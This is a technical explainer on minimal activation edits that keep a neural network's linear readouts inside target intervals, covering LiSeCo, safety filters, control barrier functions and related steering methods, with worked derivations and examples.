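# Minimal edits to a neural network's hidden activations that keep its readouts within target intervals

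## Readouts, target intervals and feedback

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network does by altering its activations while it runs, without retraining. The simplest methods add the same vector every time. A more careful controller computes one number from the activations, such as an estimate of how toxic a sentence is becoming or how high a robot arm is about to lift, and compares it with a range chosen in advance. It changes the activations only if the number is outside that range, and then by the smallest amount that brings the number back inside. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) gave this rule for language models, and *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applied it to robots.

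### Hidden activations and linear readouts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's output. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for every possible next token. The vector at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden activation. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements, contain the same kind of stack.

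An edit is a vector added to a hidden activation as it passes from one layer to the next. If layer 12 outputs x and the edit is θ, layer 13 receives x + θ and computes as usual. The network's weights do not change, so removing the edit restores the original model exactly.

To decide on an edit, a controller needs a number to go by. A linear readout supplies one by multiplying each entry of the activation by a weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant:

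r(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Both are fitted to labelled examples by running each example through the frozen network, recording the activation at the chosen layer, and choosing the w and b that bring the readouts as close as possible to the labels over the whole set.

For toxicity, Cheng and Amo Alonso took 30,000 online comments and had an existing classifier score each one. They recorded the activation of each comment's last token, because only that token has the whole comment behind it, and they fitted a separate readout at every layer on 80% of the comments. On the remaining 20%, the readouts from the middle layers were right about 90% of the time. The figure for positive versus negative sentiment was above 80%. This is cheap: fitting took about two minutes per layer, and on one model a mere 250 comments gave nearly the same accuracy as the full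 training set. (The toxicity labels came from another neural network, so a readout fitted to them inherits whatever that network gets wrong.)

Buurmeijer and colleagues used the same method for robots, except that they averaged the activations of all tokens into one vector and minimized the squared error for continuous quantities. Their readouts recovered the position of the robot's hand with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.81 and 1.00. The readouts were clearly worse at recovering the movement the model was about to command.

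This assumes that the activation encodes the quantity linearly, so that moving along one direction raises it and moving back lowers it. High accuracy on held-out examples supports this assumption for those examples, but doesn't show that later layers use that direction. An edit along it could change the readout and nothing else.

### The slab and the smallest edit

An activation is a point in a space with one axis per entry. All the points with the same readout, say r(x) = 5, form a hyperplane perpendicular to w, which is the high-dimensional equivalent of an ordinary plane. Points with a different readout form another hyperplane parallel to the first. A target interval from a lower bound L to an upper bound U therefore corresponds to a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, with thickness (U − L)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If one bound is absent, the slab becomes everything on one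 side of a single hyperplane.

As an example with two-entry activations, let w = (3, 4) and b = 1, with a target interval from 0 to 6. The activation (2, 1) has the readout 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, which is 5 too high. Since w has length 5, the activation lies at distance 1 from the slab. The minimal edit therefore has length 1 and moves the activation in the direction opposite to w. Changing only one entry takes a larger edit, lowering the first by 1.67 or the second by 1.25. For a linear readout, a one-line formula gives the minimal edit.

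The slab is bounded in only one direction, so constraining one readout leaves the activation free to vary in all the others. This is much of the method's appeal.

Cheng and Amo Alonso's readouts omit the constant b and pass the weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Because the sigmoid always increases, the allowed activations still form a slab. For example, requiring a toxicity probability of at most 1% means requiring a weighted sum of at most ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6.

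The edit should be small because the hope is to change one thing while preserving the model's other abilities. Training tunes each layer to the activations that earlier layers normally produce, so a large edit gives it unfamiliar input. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of fluency under steering to this in *Right Token, Right Time*. Many tokens already agree with the target, so steering them gains little but still displaces their activations, and these displacements add up over a long text. A minimal edit avoids this by leaving activations unchanged when their readouts are already in range.

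The length of an edit is only a proxy for the harm it does, though. It counts every direction equally, but a short move in one direction may change the outputs of later layers a lot, while a long move in another may barely change them. Cheng and Amo Alonso explicitly use length as a proxy for text quality, and whether it is a good enough one has to be tested experimentally.

It also helps to let the edit depend on the readout because a fixed push moves every readout by the same amount, as Buurmeijer and colleagues point out, and so preserves the spread between them. Suppose three tokens have readouts of 1, 4 and 9 and the target interval runs from 0 to 5. Lowering each by 4 brings the third readout to 5, inside the interval, but moves the first to −3, outside it. No fixed push can bring all three inside, because the readouts span 8 and the interval only 5. *A Geometric Account of Activation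 Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares steering methods on real activations and finds the same pattern. Methods with a single global strength matched the target score on average, but the scores of individual tokens varied widely around it.

### Open loop and closed loop

Control engineers describe this difference as open-loop versus closed-loop control. In open-loop control, the action doesn't depend on any measurement of the thing being controlled. For example, a heater on a timer runs for an hour whether the house is cold or warm. Closed-loop control, or feedback, uses such a measurement to choose the action. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, turns the furnace on when it falls a little below the chosen value (the setpoint), and turns it off when it rises a little above.

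Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* works through a car's cruise control, using a simplified model where each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% slope reduces speed by 5 mph. An open-loop controller set for 65 mph holds the throttle at 6.5 degrees, so the car goes 65 mph on the flat and 60 mph on a 1% slope. A closed-loop controller opens the throttle by 10 degrees for every mph the car is below the set speed, and the same slope then slows the car by about 0.05 mph.

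On level ground, the feedback version settles at about 64.4 mph, because a car going exactly 65 would get no throttle. Engineers call this shortfall the steady-state error and the multiplier of 10 the gain. Raising the gain shrinks the error, but too much gain makes the loop unstable, as when a public-address system squeals.

A steering vector, an edit of fixed direction and size, is like a heater on a timer, which runs regardless of the room's temperature. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) describe fixed steering of robots this way in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their unsteered robot model completed 71.37% of a set of simulated tasks, and strong fixed steering reduced that to as little as 1.8%.

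### Where the loop can run

The term "closed loop" doesn't specify what is measured or how soon the measurement can affect the next action. In a neural network, the loop can be closed in three places, and it isn't always clear from the literature which one is meant.

The shortest feedback loop runs within a single layer. The controller reads the activation, computes the edit and adds it before the next layer starts. If the readout is linear, the controller can calculate the readout's new value in advance, so it doesn't need to check the result, and there is no settling time or steady-state error. Cheng and Amo Alonso's method works this way. It treats each layer separately and doesn't account for how an edit at layer 12 changes the activation at layer 13.

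Feedback can also run from layer to layer, so that the error remaining after one layer shapes the edit at the next. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) builds each edit this way from the current error, the sum of the errors at earlier layers and the latest change in the error. The error is the difference between the network's average activations on two sets of example prompts, one showing the wanted behavior and one the unwanted. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that the method is effectively open loop because its signals are computed beforehand. That seems right for the version that simply adds a vector, since it uses feedback only to construct the edits and then applies the same ones to every prompt. Their own method measures the activation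 at each layer during the run and scales the edit by the error.

The widest feedback loop passes through the model's output. A language model's next token becomes part of its input, and a robot's movement changes what its camera sees, so an edit also affects later readouts. Controlling some quantities, such as speed, requires this loop. The kind of VLA that Babu and colleagues steer computes each movement from the current observation alone, but speed can only be measured across several movements. Their controller therefore compares the robot's behavior so far with a target and resets the strength of the edit at every step.

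Eshraghi and colleagues close the same loop over tokens. They fix the size of the push and use feedback to decide which tokens get it, under a budget that limits the share of steered tokens. At each token their controller, CLABS, takes the shortfall e between a setpoint and the standardized readout, and updates a running average of past shortfalls:

ē ← (1 − β)ē + βe

It then steers with probability p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē, cut off at 0 and 1, where κₚ and κᵢ are gains and p₀ keeps the controller within its budget. Because ē averages shortfalls over time, a sustained drift leads to more steering than a passing dip. With β = 0.2, for instance, one isolated shortfall of 1 raises ē to 0.2, while five in a row raise it to 0.67. A simpler rule that steers whenever the current readout is low responds the same way at each low readout, whether the shortfall is isolated or part of a drift.

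Both rules shifted behavior more than other ways of allocating the same budget, in tests on two language models and three kinds of target. CLABS did best when the budget was small. Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that the loop is stable for suitable gains, but only for a simplified linear model of how one push affects the next token.

These loops can nest. Buurmeijer and colleagues reapply the single-layer rule each time the robot's model runs, so each correction starts from a scene that earlier corrections helped produce.

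### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso also distinguish steering from control. In their usage, steering means pushing the network's activations or outputs toward a desired outcome without any guarantee of reaching it. Control means specifying a set of acceptable values, usually as numbers, and enforcing it.

This distinction is separate from the one between open and closed loop. The cruise control above measures constantly but never reaches 65 mph, and CLABS makes a weighted random choice. Both use feedback, but neither enforces a range. The minimal edit does, because it is the shortest of the edits that land inside the slab.

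The guarantee covers only the readout. Cheng and Amo Alonso call control of a model's behavior an open problem and present their method as a step toward it at the level of activations. Buurmeijer and colleagues write that "This guarantee concerns the observer output", where "observer" is their word for a readout. The textbook's thermostat has the same limitation. If it is set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, it will work perfectly while someone in the study freezes.

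Cheng and Amo Alonso also state that keeping the readout in range would ensure that the text is in range if the readout equaled, at every point of activation space, the score the finished text receives. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, so experiments are needed to measure how closely behavior follows the readout.

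## Up to 2023: fixed steering vectors and the engineers' rule of least correction

The minimal edit combines two older ideas, one from machine learning and one from control engineering. Between 2019 and 2023, machine-learning researchers learned to change what a language model writes by editing its hidden activations, but in their best-known methods they applied the edit without checking whether a given text needed it. Control engineers already had such a check in their safety filters for cars and robots. These filters change a planned command only if it would violate a bound, and then as little as possible.

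### Gradient steps at every token

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 without retraining it. They paired it with a small attribute model, which estimates how likely a text is to have some property. For a topic such as science, the attribute model was only a word list, and the score was the log of the total probability that GPT-2 gave those words as the next token. For sentiment, it was a one-layer classifier on averaged activations.

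As GPT-2 reads, each layer stores vectors for every past token, and the processing of later tokens draws on them. Dathathri and colleagues edited this stored history H. Before each new token they ran the network forward to get the attribute score, then backward to get the gradient g, the direction in which a small change to the history raises the score fastest. They then updated the edit ΔH:

ΔH ← ΔH + αg/‖g‖^γ

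Here α is a step size and γ sets how much the step's length depends on the gradient's length. They repeated this update 3 to 10 times, ran the network forward with the edited history, and drew the next token. On its own, the procedure soon produces unrealistic text that scores well. To prevent this, they penalized drift from GPT-2's original next-token probabilities and sampled from a blend of the edited and original probabilities.

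Human raters judged 11.1% of GPT-2's passages to be on topic without the edits and 46.9% with them, while fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Sentiment was harder to control, with accuracy rising from 19.3% to 39.6% and fluency falling from 3.54 to 2.79. The highest sentiment accuracy, 73.7%, came from combining the edits with generating several passages and keeping the highest-scoring one. Selection alone, without the edits, gave 41.5%. On prompts that an adversary had optimized to provoke toxic output, the edits cut the rate of such output from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, the rate fell for two and rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

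The method is slow because every gradient step needs a backward pass through the network. It also has no stopping rule, because it doesn't specify a score that counts as good enough. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the property becomes certain, which could make the edits smaller on text that already complies, but dividing by ‖g‖^γ cancels some of this effect, or all of it when γ = 1.

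### Vectors computed in advance

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a backward pass. Its method, activation addition, runs the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. The user multiplies this difference, the steering vector, by a coefficient c and adds it at the same layer, starting from the first token of the user's prompt. The same vector can be reused with any later prompt.

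Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's outputs that mentioned wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The effects on toxicity were much smaller. On the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text, a rough measure of disfluency) rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On LLaMA-3, the toxicity score fell from 0.114 to 0.108 with almost no loss of fluency. Shifting the sentiment of film reviews multiplied perplexity by roughly 1.5 to 3. Turner and colleagues chose the layer and the coefficient c by grid search, usually trying values of c between 3 and 20. The method then applies the same shift to every prompt, even one that is already loving.

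Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, came closer to the later controllers, because they did fit readouts. They wanted LLaMA-7B to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Each layer of LLaMA contains attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Li and colleagues fitted a linear readout to every head, using its activations on true and false answers. Many heads did no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. They kept the 48 most accurate heads and, at every generated token, shifted each one by

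ασθ

where θ is a direction of length 1 associated with truth, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α is a strength, set at 15.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a score combining truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The gain on plain LLaMA-7B was smaller, from 30.5% to 43.5%, and putting example answers in the prompt did better, at 49.5%. The combined score was highest at an intermediate strength α, because at higher strengths the model increasingly answered "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative.

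This method uses its readouts to select heads, not to decide when to intervene. The shift is the same for every input, so Li and colleagues could write it permanently into the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. An edit that depends on the current activation can't be built in this way. Li and colleagues call the method minimally invasive, by which they mean that it leaves most heads alone.

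They compared two choices for θ, the readout's own weight vector and the direction from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. With α tuned separately for each, the weight vector brought the combined score to 34.8%, barely above the 31.2% of a random direction, while the difference of averages reached 42.3%. The shortest edit that changes a linear readout by a given amount always runs along its weights. So on this model and benchmark, the shortest edit to the readout was a poor way to change behavior, although it disturbed the model's other predictions less than the difference of averages did.

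### The safety filter

A safety filter sits between a machine and the planner that issues its commands. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes it as detecting candidate actions that could lead to a violation later and modifying them to preserve safety. The filter has to consider later violations because a car can be at a legal distance from the one in front and already be going too fast to stop in time.

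Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, turned this into a calculation that a controller can repeat many times a second. They describe the safe region by a function h of the machine's state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside the region and h(x) = 0 on its boundary. A simple form of their condition on the command u is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly. Close to it, the permitted rate of fall shrinks toward zero, so a system that starts inside never leaves. A stricter rule, dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, would also be safe, but it would forbid the system to approach the boundary at all. Imposing a condition only at the boundary makes the controller switch abruptly, which can cause chattering.

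For many machines the command enters the equations of motion linearly, so that dh/dt = p(x) + q(x)·u. Here p is the rate of change with no command and q gives the effect of each part of the command. The condition then becomes q·u ≥ c, with c = −p − γh, which is a half-space of allowed commands. If the planned command u₀ lies in it, the filter does nothing. Otherwise it moves to the nearest allowed point:

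u = u₀ + max(0, c − q·u₀) · q/‖q‖²

Finding the smallest squared change under linear constraints is a simple quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Ames and colleagues' program has a second constraint for the goal, such as reaching a set speed. They make this constraint soft, so the controller can miss the goal with a penalty, but keep the safety constraint hard, so it must always hold. To prove that the resulting command varies smoothly with the state, they rewrite the program as a search for the command with the smallest weighted distance from the one it would choose without constraints.

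Their main example is adaptive cruise control. The car should hold a chosen speed but keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, so h is the gap in meters minus 1.8 times the speed. Suppose the car travels at 22 m/s behind another doing 10 m/s, and γ is 0.2 per second. The condition limits acceleration to (10 − 22 + 0.2h)/1.8. At a gap of 150 m the limit is +5.6 m/s², which doesn't affect a driver holding a steady speed. The limit reaches zero at about 100 m, where braking begins, and at 60 m the car must brake at 4.4 m/s² or more, before the gap reaches the 39.6 m minimum for that speed.

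In Ames and colleagues' simulation, which uses a related barrier condition, the car cruised at its set speed while the gap allowed and then settled to the speed of the car ahead. It also braked and accelerated harder than comfort limits permit, because the program did not limit the force. Ames and colleagues then designed a smaller safe region, from which permitted braking is always enough to stay safe. Without such a redesign, a filter can reach a state where no available command satisfies the condition.

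Engineers have since used these filters widely. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers automotive systems and robots walking over stepping stones. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three newer designs by the set of states in which each stays inactive, a natural measure of how little a filter interferes. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) addresses a known drawback of the method, which is that the corrected system can settle at an unwanted resting point. For example, if a robot is heading straight for a pillar with its goal directly behind, the smallest correction slows it to a halt.

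Within a single layer, the problem is easier than it is for a vehicle on the road. An edit changes the activation directly, so the controller needs no equations of motion and no limit on the rate of approach. The problem becomes difficult again when the controller must account for an edit's effects many tokens later. *Human-AI Safety* proposes dialogue filters that would look ahead in this way. In its example, an assistant changes its instruction in advance to specify a microwave-safe bowl. Researchers began learning barrier functions for language models in 2025.

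### Least change in the weights

Machine learning had its own version of least correction, applied to weights. In *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006) studied linear predictors that learn from one example at a time. In the regression version, each example has a correct value, and a tolerance around that value sets the target interval. If the prediction w·x falls inside the interval, the algorithm leaves the weights w unchanged (the passive part). If it falls outside, the algorithm makes the smallest change to w that brings the prediction to the edge of the interval (the aggressive part).

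The passive-aggressive update is the minimal edit with the roles of weights and activation swapped. In the earlier two-entry example, the minimal edit moved x along w to lower the readout from 11 to 6. The passive-aggressive update instead moves w = (3, 4) along x = (2, 1), by (−2, −1). The new weights (1, 3) also give a readout of 6. But the change to w affects every later input, whereas an edit to x affects only the current one. One mislabeled example can do lasting damage, so Crammer and colleagues also give versions that limit the size of the update.

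Meulemans, Tristany Farinha and colleagues (2021), in *Credit Assignment in Neural Networks through Deep Feedback Control*, used corrections to activations to compute weight changes. They wanted to find how the brain might learn without backpropagation, the standard training algorithm, which passes errors backward through the layers in a separate phase. For each training example, they set a target slightly better than the network's current output. A feedback controller then adjusted the activations of all layers at once, using both the present error and a running sum of past errors, until the output reached the target.

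Since a network has far more hidden activations than outputs, infinitely many corrections to the activations could bring the outputs to their target. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for small corrections and suitable feedback connections, the controller settles on the smallest one. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity arriving through it and to the difference between the receiving neuron's activity under control and the activity its inputs alone would produce, so the weights into a neuron that the controller didn't have to move stay the same. Under the same conditions, these changes are proportional to the smallest weight changes, weighted by how active each layer's inputs are, that would make the network hit the target without the controller. The controller runs only during training and aims at a setpoint.

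On handwritten digits, the method had a test error of 2.25%, against 2.08% for backpropagation. On the harder task of compressing and reconstructing the digits, its loss was 0.113, against 0.094 for backpropagation, and rose to 0.334 when the feedback connections were fixed rather than learned. The loop can also become unstable if those connections are wrong. Simulating it until it settles takes so much computation that Meulemans and colleagues did not try large problems.

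Five years later, *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun et al., 2026) applied the idea to catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of old skills when it trains on new ones. The method adds a second signal, the preservation signal, to the activations. This signal grows when the current input uses weights that mattered for earlier tasks and have since moved. The learning signal has to overcome it, and the method looks for the smallest learning signal that still brings the loss to a minimum. Changes that would disturb old skills need a larger learning signal, so the method tends to avoid them.

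In the hard test, a network learns classes in batches and must then tell all of them apart without being told which batch an image came from. The method reached 51.4% on digits, where three standard techniques that penalize changes to important weights got about 20%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reached 50.2% against about 21%. Storing 200 old examples and replaying them did better, reaching 71.1% on digits and 62.3% on CIFAR-10. De Haan and colleagues call their work a proof of principle, because running the dynamics to equilibrium at every learning step doesn't scale well to larger networks.

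### A language model as a system to control

By 2023 some control theorists had begun to analyze language models themselves. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, asked whether someone who can only choose prompts can bring a model to any state. Engineers call a system controllable if suitable inputs can take it wherever one wants. The question matters before anyone designs a controller, because no controller can reach a state that the inputs can't produce. (Tabuada had also worked on the barrier-function paper with Ames.)

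Soatto and colleagues define "meaning" formally and adopt a stronger notion of controllability, in which the model reaches the desired state almost certainly. They conclude that a well-trained model is controllable when restricted to its meaningful states, but point out that an adversary could use the same controllability to steer the model toward any state.

Their control input is the prompt, which consists of discrete words, so the smallest sufficient change has no simple formula. Cheng and Amo Alonso cite this work as an earlier use of control theory on text generation. They apply the control input to the hidden activations instead, where the smallest sufficient change does have a simple formula.

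## 2024: the smallest edit that keeps one readout in range

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, May 2024) introduced LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), a rule for keeping a model's estimated probability of toxicity below an upper bound. In a later version for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), Cheng and Amo Alonso extended the rule to an interval with a lower and an upper bound. The rule solves a simplified form of the problem of choosing the edits at all layers together.

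### The problem over all layers

Suppose a network has T layers, and the controller may add an edit θₜ to the activation xₜ at each layer t. It should make the total squared length of the edits,

‖θ₁‖² + ‖θ₂‖² + … + ‖θ_T‖²

as small as possible under two constraints. After each edit, the readout at that layer must lie in the target interval:

L ≤ wₜ·(xₜ + θₜ) + bₜ ≤ U

And each activation must be the one that the network computes from the edited activation before it:

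xₜ₊₁ = layerₜ(xₜ + θₜ)

The second constraint makes the problem hard, because an edit at layer 5 changes the readouts at every later layer.

Control theorists usually solve this kind of problem by dynamic programming, which works backward from the last layer. It finds the best edit there for any activation that might arrive, then the best edit at the layer before, taking into account the size of the last edit that will then be needed, and so on back to the start. Cheng and colleagues point out that a language model's layers are highly non-convex functions. An edit can therefore be better than all similar edits and still be far from the best one, so there is no formula for the solution and no guarantee that a search has found it. Working backward would also require gradients through the network at every generated token, a requirement that made Dathathri and colleagues' method slow.

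The sum runs over layers, so even an exact solution wouldn't account for how an edit affects tokens the model has yet to generate.

### One layer at a time

LiSeCo drops the constraint that links the layers. When an activation x arrives at a layer, the controller solves a small problem for that layer alone:

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to L ≤ w·(x + θ) + b ≤ U

The bounds still hold at every edited layer because the controller reads the activation that arrives there, which includes the effects of all earlier edits. The edits together therefore meet every constraint of the full problem, but they may be larger in total than necessary.

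Choosing each layer's edit without considering later layers can make the total edit much larger than necessary. Suppose each layer's activation is a single number, which is also the readout. Layer 1 produces 1, and layer 2 triples its input. The upper bound is 4 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2. A controller that works layer by layer leaves the 1 unchanged because it is within bounds, then subtracts 2 from the 3 at layer 2, for a total squared length of 4. A controller that looked ahead would subtract 0.6 at layer 1, so that layer 2 produced 1.2 instead of 3, and then subtract 0.2 at layer 2. The total squared length would be 0.4, a tenth as much.

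Cheng and colleagues accept this because the length of the edits was only a stand-in for similarity to the original model, whereas the bounds are the purpose of the method. That is reasonable for the bounds, but it doesn't ensure text quality, since nothing limits the total size of the separate corrections. Controllers that plan across layers, using a linear approximation of each layer, followed in 2025 and 2026.

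### Deriving the rule

Let r = w·x + b be the readout before the edit. Since the readout is linear, an edit θ changes it to exactly r + w·θ. The problem for one layer is therefore to minimize ‖θ‖² subject to

L − r − w·θ ≤ 0 and r + w·θ − U ≤ 0

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions characterize the solution of such a problem. They attach a multiplier, a number that cannot be negative, to each bound. With λ_L for the lower bound and λ_U for the upper one, the objective and the bounds combine into a single function called the Lagrangian:

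‖θ‖² + λ_L(L − r − w·θ) + λ_U(r + w·θ − U)

At the solution, the gradient of this function with respect to θ is zero, both bounds hold, and a multiplier can be positive only if the edited readout lies exactly on its bound. The gradient condition is

2θ − λ_L w + λ_U w = 0, so θ = ½(λ_L − λ_U)w

This means the edit must run along w, whichever bound applies. Its size depends on where the readout starts.

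If r is above U, the edit has to lower the readout, which requires λ_U to be positive. The edited readout then lies exactly on the upper bound, so r + w·θ = U. It can't also lie on the lower bound when L is less than U, so λ_L = 0 and θ = −½λ_U w. Substituting this into r + w·θ = U gives λ_U = 2(r − U)/‖w‖², and hence

θ = (U − r)w/‖w‖²

If r is below L, the same steps with the multipliers exchanged give

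θ = (L − r)w/‖w‖²

If r is already between the bounds, θ = 0 satisfies every condition with both multipliers at zero.

In general, the KKT conditions identify only candidates, but here the candidate is the unique minimum because the squared length is strictly convex and the bounds are linear. A shorter argument confirms this. The size of the change in the readout, |w·θ|, is at most ‖w‖‖θ‖, so any edit that shifts the readout by d has length at least |d|/‖w‖. An edit along w that produces this shift has exactly that length.

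When the readout is outside its interval, the edit is the nearest bound minus the readout, times w, divided by the squared length of w. This is the safety filter formula from control engineering, with "no edit" as the planned command. The size of the edit grows continuously from zero as the readout leaves the interval.

### A worked example

Let w = (3, 4) and b = 0, so that ‖w‖² = 25, with a target interval from 2 to 5.

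| Activation | Readout | Nearest bound | Edit | New activation | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 | 5 | (−0.24, −0.32) | (0.76, 0.68) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | none needed | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | (0.36, 0.48) | (1.36, −0.52) | 2 |

For the first activation, the readout is 2 too high, so the edit is −2/25 times (3, 4), or (−0.24, −0.32). The nonzero edits have lengths 0.4 and 0.6 and point in opposite directions.

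No fixed edit can bring every readout into the interval, because it shifts them all by the same amount, and they span 8 while the interval is only 3 wide. The best fixed edit lowers them all by 2, which puts the first two on the bounds at 5 and 2 and moves the last to −3.

A fixed edit tuned on the average readout would be zero, because the three readouts average 3.33, which is inside the interval. Two of the three readouts would still be out of range.

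*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) finds the affine edit (a matrix times the activation, plus a constant) that changes the activations of one class of text, such as toxic text, as little as possible while making their average equal to that of the other class. This edit adds the difference between the two averages to every activation in the class, which makes it an ordinary steering vector. Because the requirement applies only to the average, the edit can be minimal and still leave individual readouts outside the target interval. LiSeCo applies its requirement to each activation separately, so its edit depends on the activation. *Representation Surgery* also solves the case in which the spread of the two classes must match as well as the average, where the edit stretches or compresses the activations in addition to shifting them.

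*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* scores an activation by the cosine of its angle with a chosen direction. It found that, on real activations, solving for a separate strength at each token removed almost all of the scatter in this score that a single global strength leaves.

### Probabilities and single bounds

A readout that ends in a sigmoid σ needs one more step. The controller converts each bound p into a bound of ln(p/(1 − p)) on the weighted sum, once and in advance, and then applies the rule to that sum. The same approach works for any strictly increasing function that has an inverse. (The proof in the TMLR version contains a slip here, because its final formula has the sigmoid where the inverse belongs. Taken literally, a 1% bound would become a weighted sum of σ(0.01) ≈ 0.50, which corresponds to a probability of 62%.)

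The May 2024 version has two scores per activation, one for non-toxic and one for toxic text, and converts them to probabilities with a softmax, which generalizes the sigmoid to several classes. Let w be the weights of the non-toxic score minus those of the toxic one. The toxic probability is then at most p when w·x is at least ln(1/p − 1), and the edit for an activation that fails this test is

θ = (ln(1/p − 1) − w·x)w/‖w‖²

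Cheng and colleagues describe the result as guaranteed "in probability". Here, the probability is the readout's estimate of how likely the text is to be toxic. The edit is deterministic and, apart from rounding error, guarantees that this estimate will not exceed p.

A tight upper bound on a probability requires only a somewhat longer edit than a loose one. If a toxicity readout has weights w = (3, 4), the activation (1, 1) has a weighted sum of 7 and a toxic probability of 99.9%. Lowering that probability to 10% takes an edit of length 1.84, and lowering it to 1% takes 2.32. Each further factor of ten adds about 0.46. No edit can meet an upper bound of exactly zero, since no finite weighted sum gives a probability of zero, and a lower bound of zero never requires an edit.

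However, intervals of equal width in probability can constrain the activations very differently. The interval from 49% to 51% spans only 0.08 in the weighted sum, while the interval from 97% to 99% spans 1.12, which is fourteen times as wide. The second interval therefore leaves the activations far more freedom.

With only one bound, one of the three cases disappears. For a lower bound τ the rule becomes

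θ = max(0, τ − r)w/‖w‖²

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) derives this formula from the same KKT conditions, for models that write text about images. Its readout should stay above τ as long as the text is grounded. The published formula adds 0.000001 to the denominator to prevent division by zero if w vanishes, so the edited readout stops slightly short of the bound. In the worked example the shortfall would be a negligible 4 parts in 100 million of the correction, but it grows if the entries of w are tiny.

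### The algorithm and its cost

After fitting the readouts and choosing the interval, the designer stores w, ‖w‖² and the bounds for each layer. While the model runs, the controller applies the rule to each layer's output before the next layer starts. The May 2024 version does this at every layer, while the TMLR version starts at about the eighth because readouts of earlier layers are less accurate. The controller doesn't depend on how a layer computes its output, so the method works for any layered network.

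Checking the readouts takes little computation. Llama-3-8B, one of the models Cheng and colleagues used, has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. The readout weights for all layers total about 131,000 numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model, and each check takes one multiplication per entry plus a sum.

In practice, with one text at a time, the average time per token rose by 8% to 17%, from 0.113 to 0.132 seconds on Llama-3-8B, from 0.095 to 0.109 on Pythia-6.9B and from 0.157 to 0.169 on Mistral-7B. That is roughly half a millisecond per layer. A few thousand multiplications take far less time than that on a graphics processor, so most of the slowdown probably comes from how the code wraps each layer.

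### Setpoints and fixed budgets

If L = U, the interval is a single setpoint. The formula still holds, but every activation that isn't already on the hyperplane gets an edit. With a setpoint of 3.5 in the worked example, the edits are (−0.42, −0.56), (−0.06, −0.08) and (0.54, 0.72). Their squared lengths add up to 1.31, compared with 0.52 for the interval from 2 to 5.

The edit also loses information, because it gives all activations the same readout and later layers can no longer use the variation along w. An interval preserves that variation for activations inside it and removes it only for those outside, which all end up on a bound.

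The problem can also be turned around. Instead of fixing the interval and minimizing the edit, one can fix the length of the edit and ask for the best readout. If a lower readout is better and the squared length may be at most β, the solution is

θ = −√β · w/‖w‖

(The theorem in the TMLR version omits the minus sign, and without it the edit would raise the readout.) Cheng and Amo Alonso present this formulation for users who care more about naturalness than about a hard limit on toxicity.

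The solution to the reversed problem does not depend on the activation x, so it is again a steering vector. With β = 0.25 and the example's w, the edit is (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the three readouts from 7, 4 and −1 to 4.5, 1.5 and −3.5. A steering vector along the readout's weights is therefore also optimal for moving a readout as far as possible with a given amount of disturbance, but it is a poor way to keep the readout in a range.

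### Activation transport and LoReFT

When the readout is out of range, the edit is an affine function of the activation. Let c be the bound that it has to reach. Then

θ = Mx + m, with M = −wwᵀ/‖w‖² and m = (c − b)w/‖w‖²

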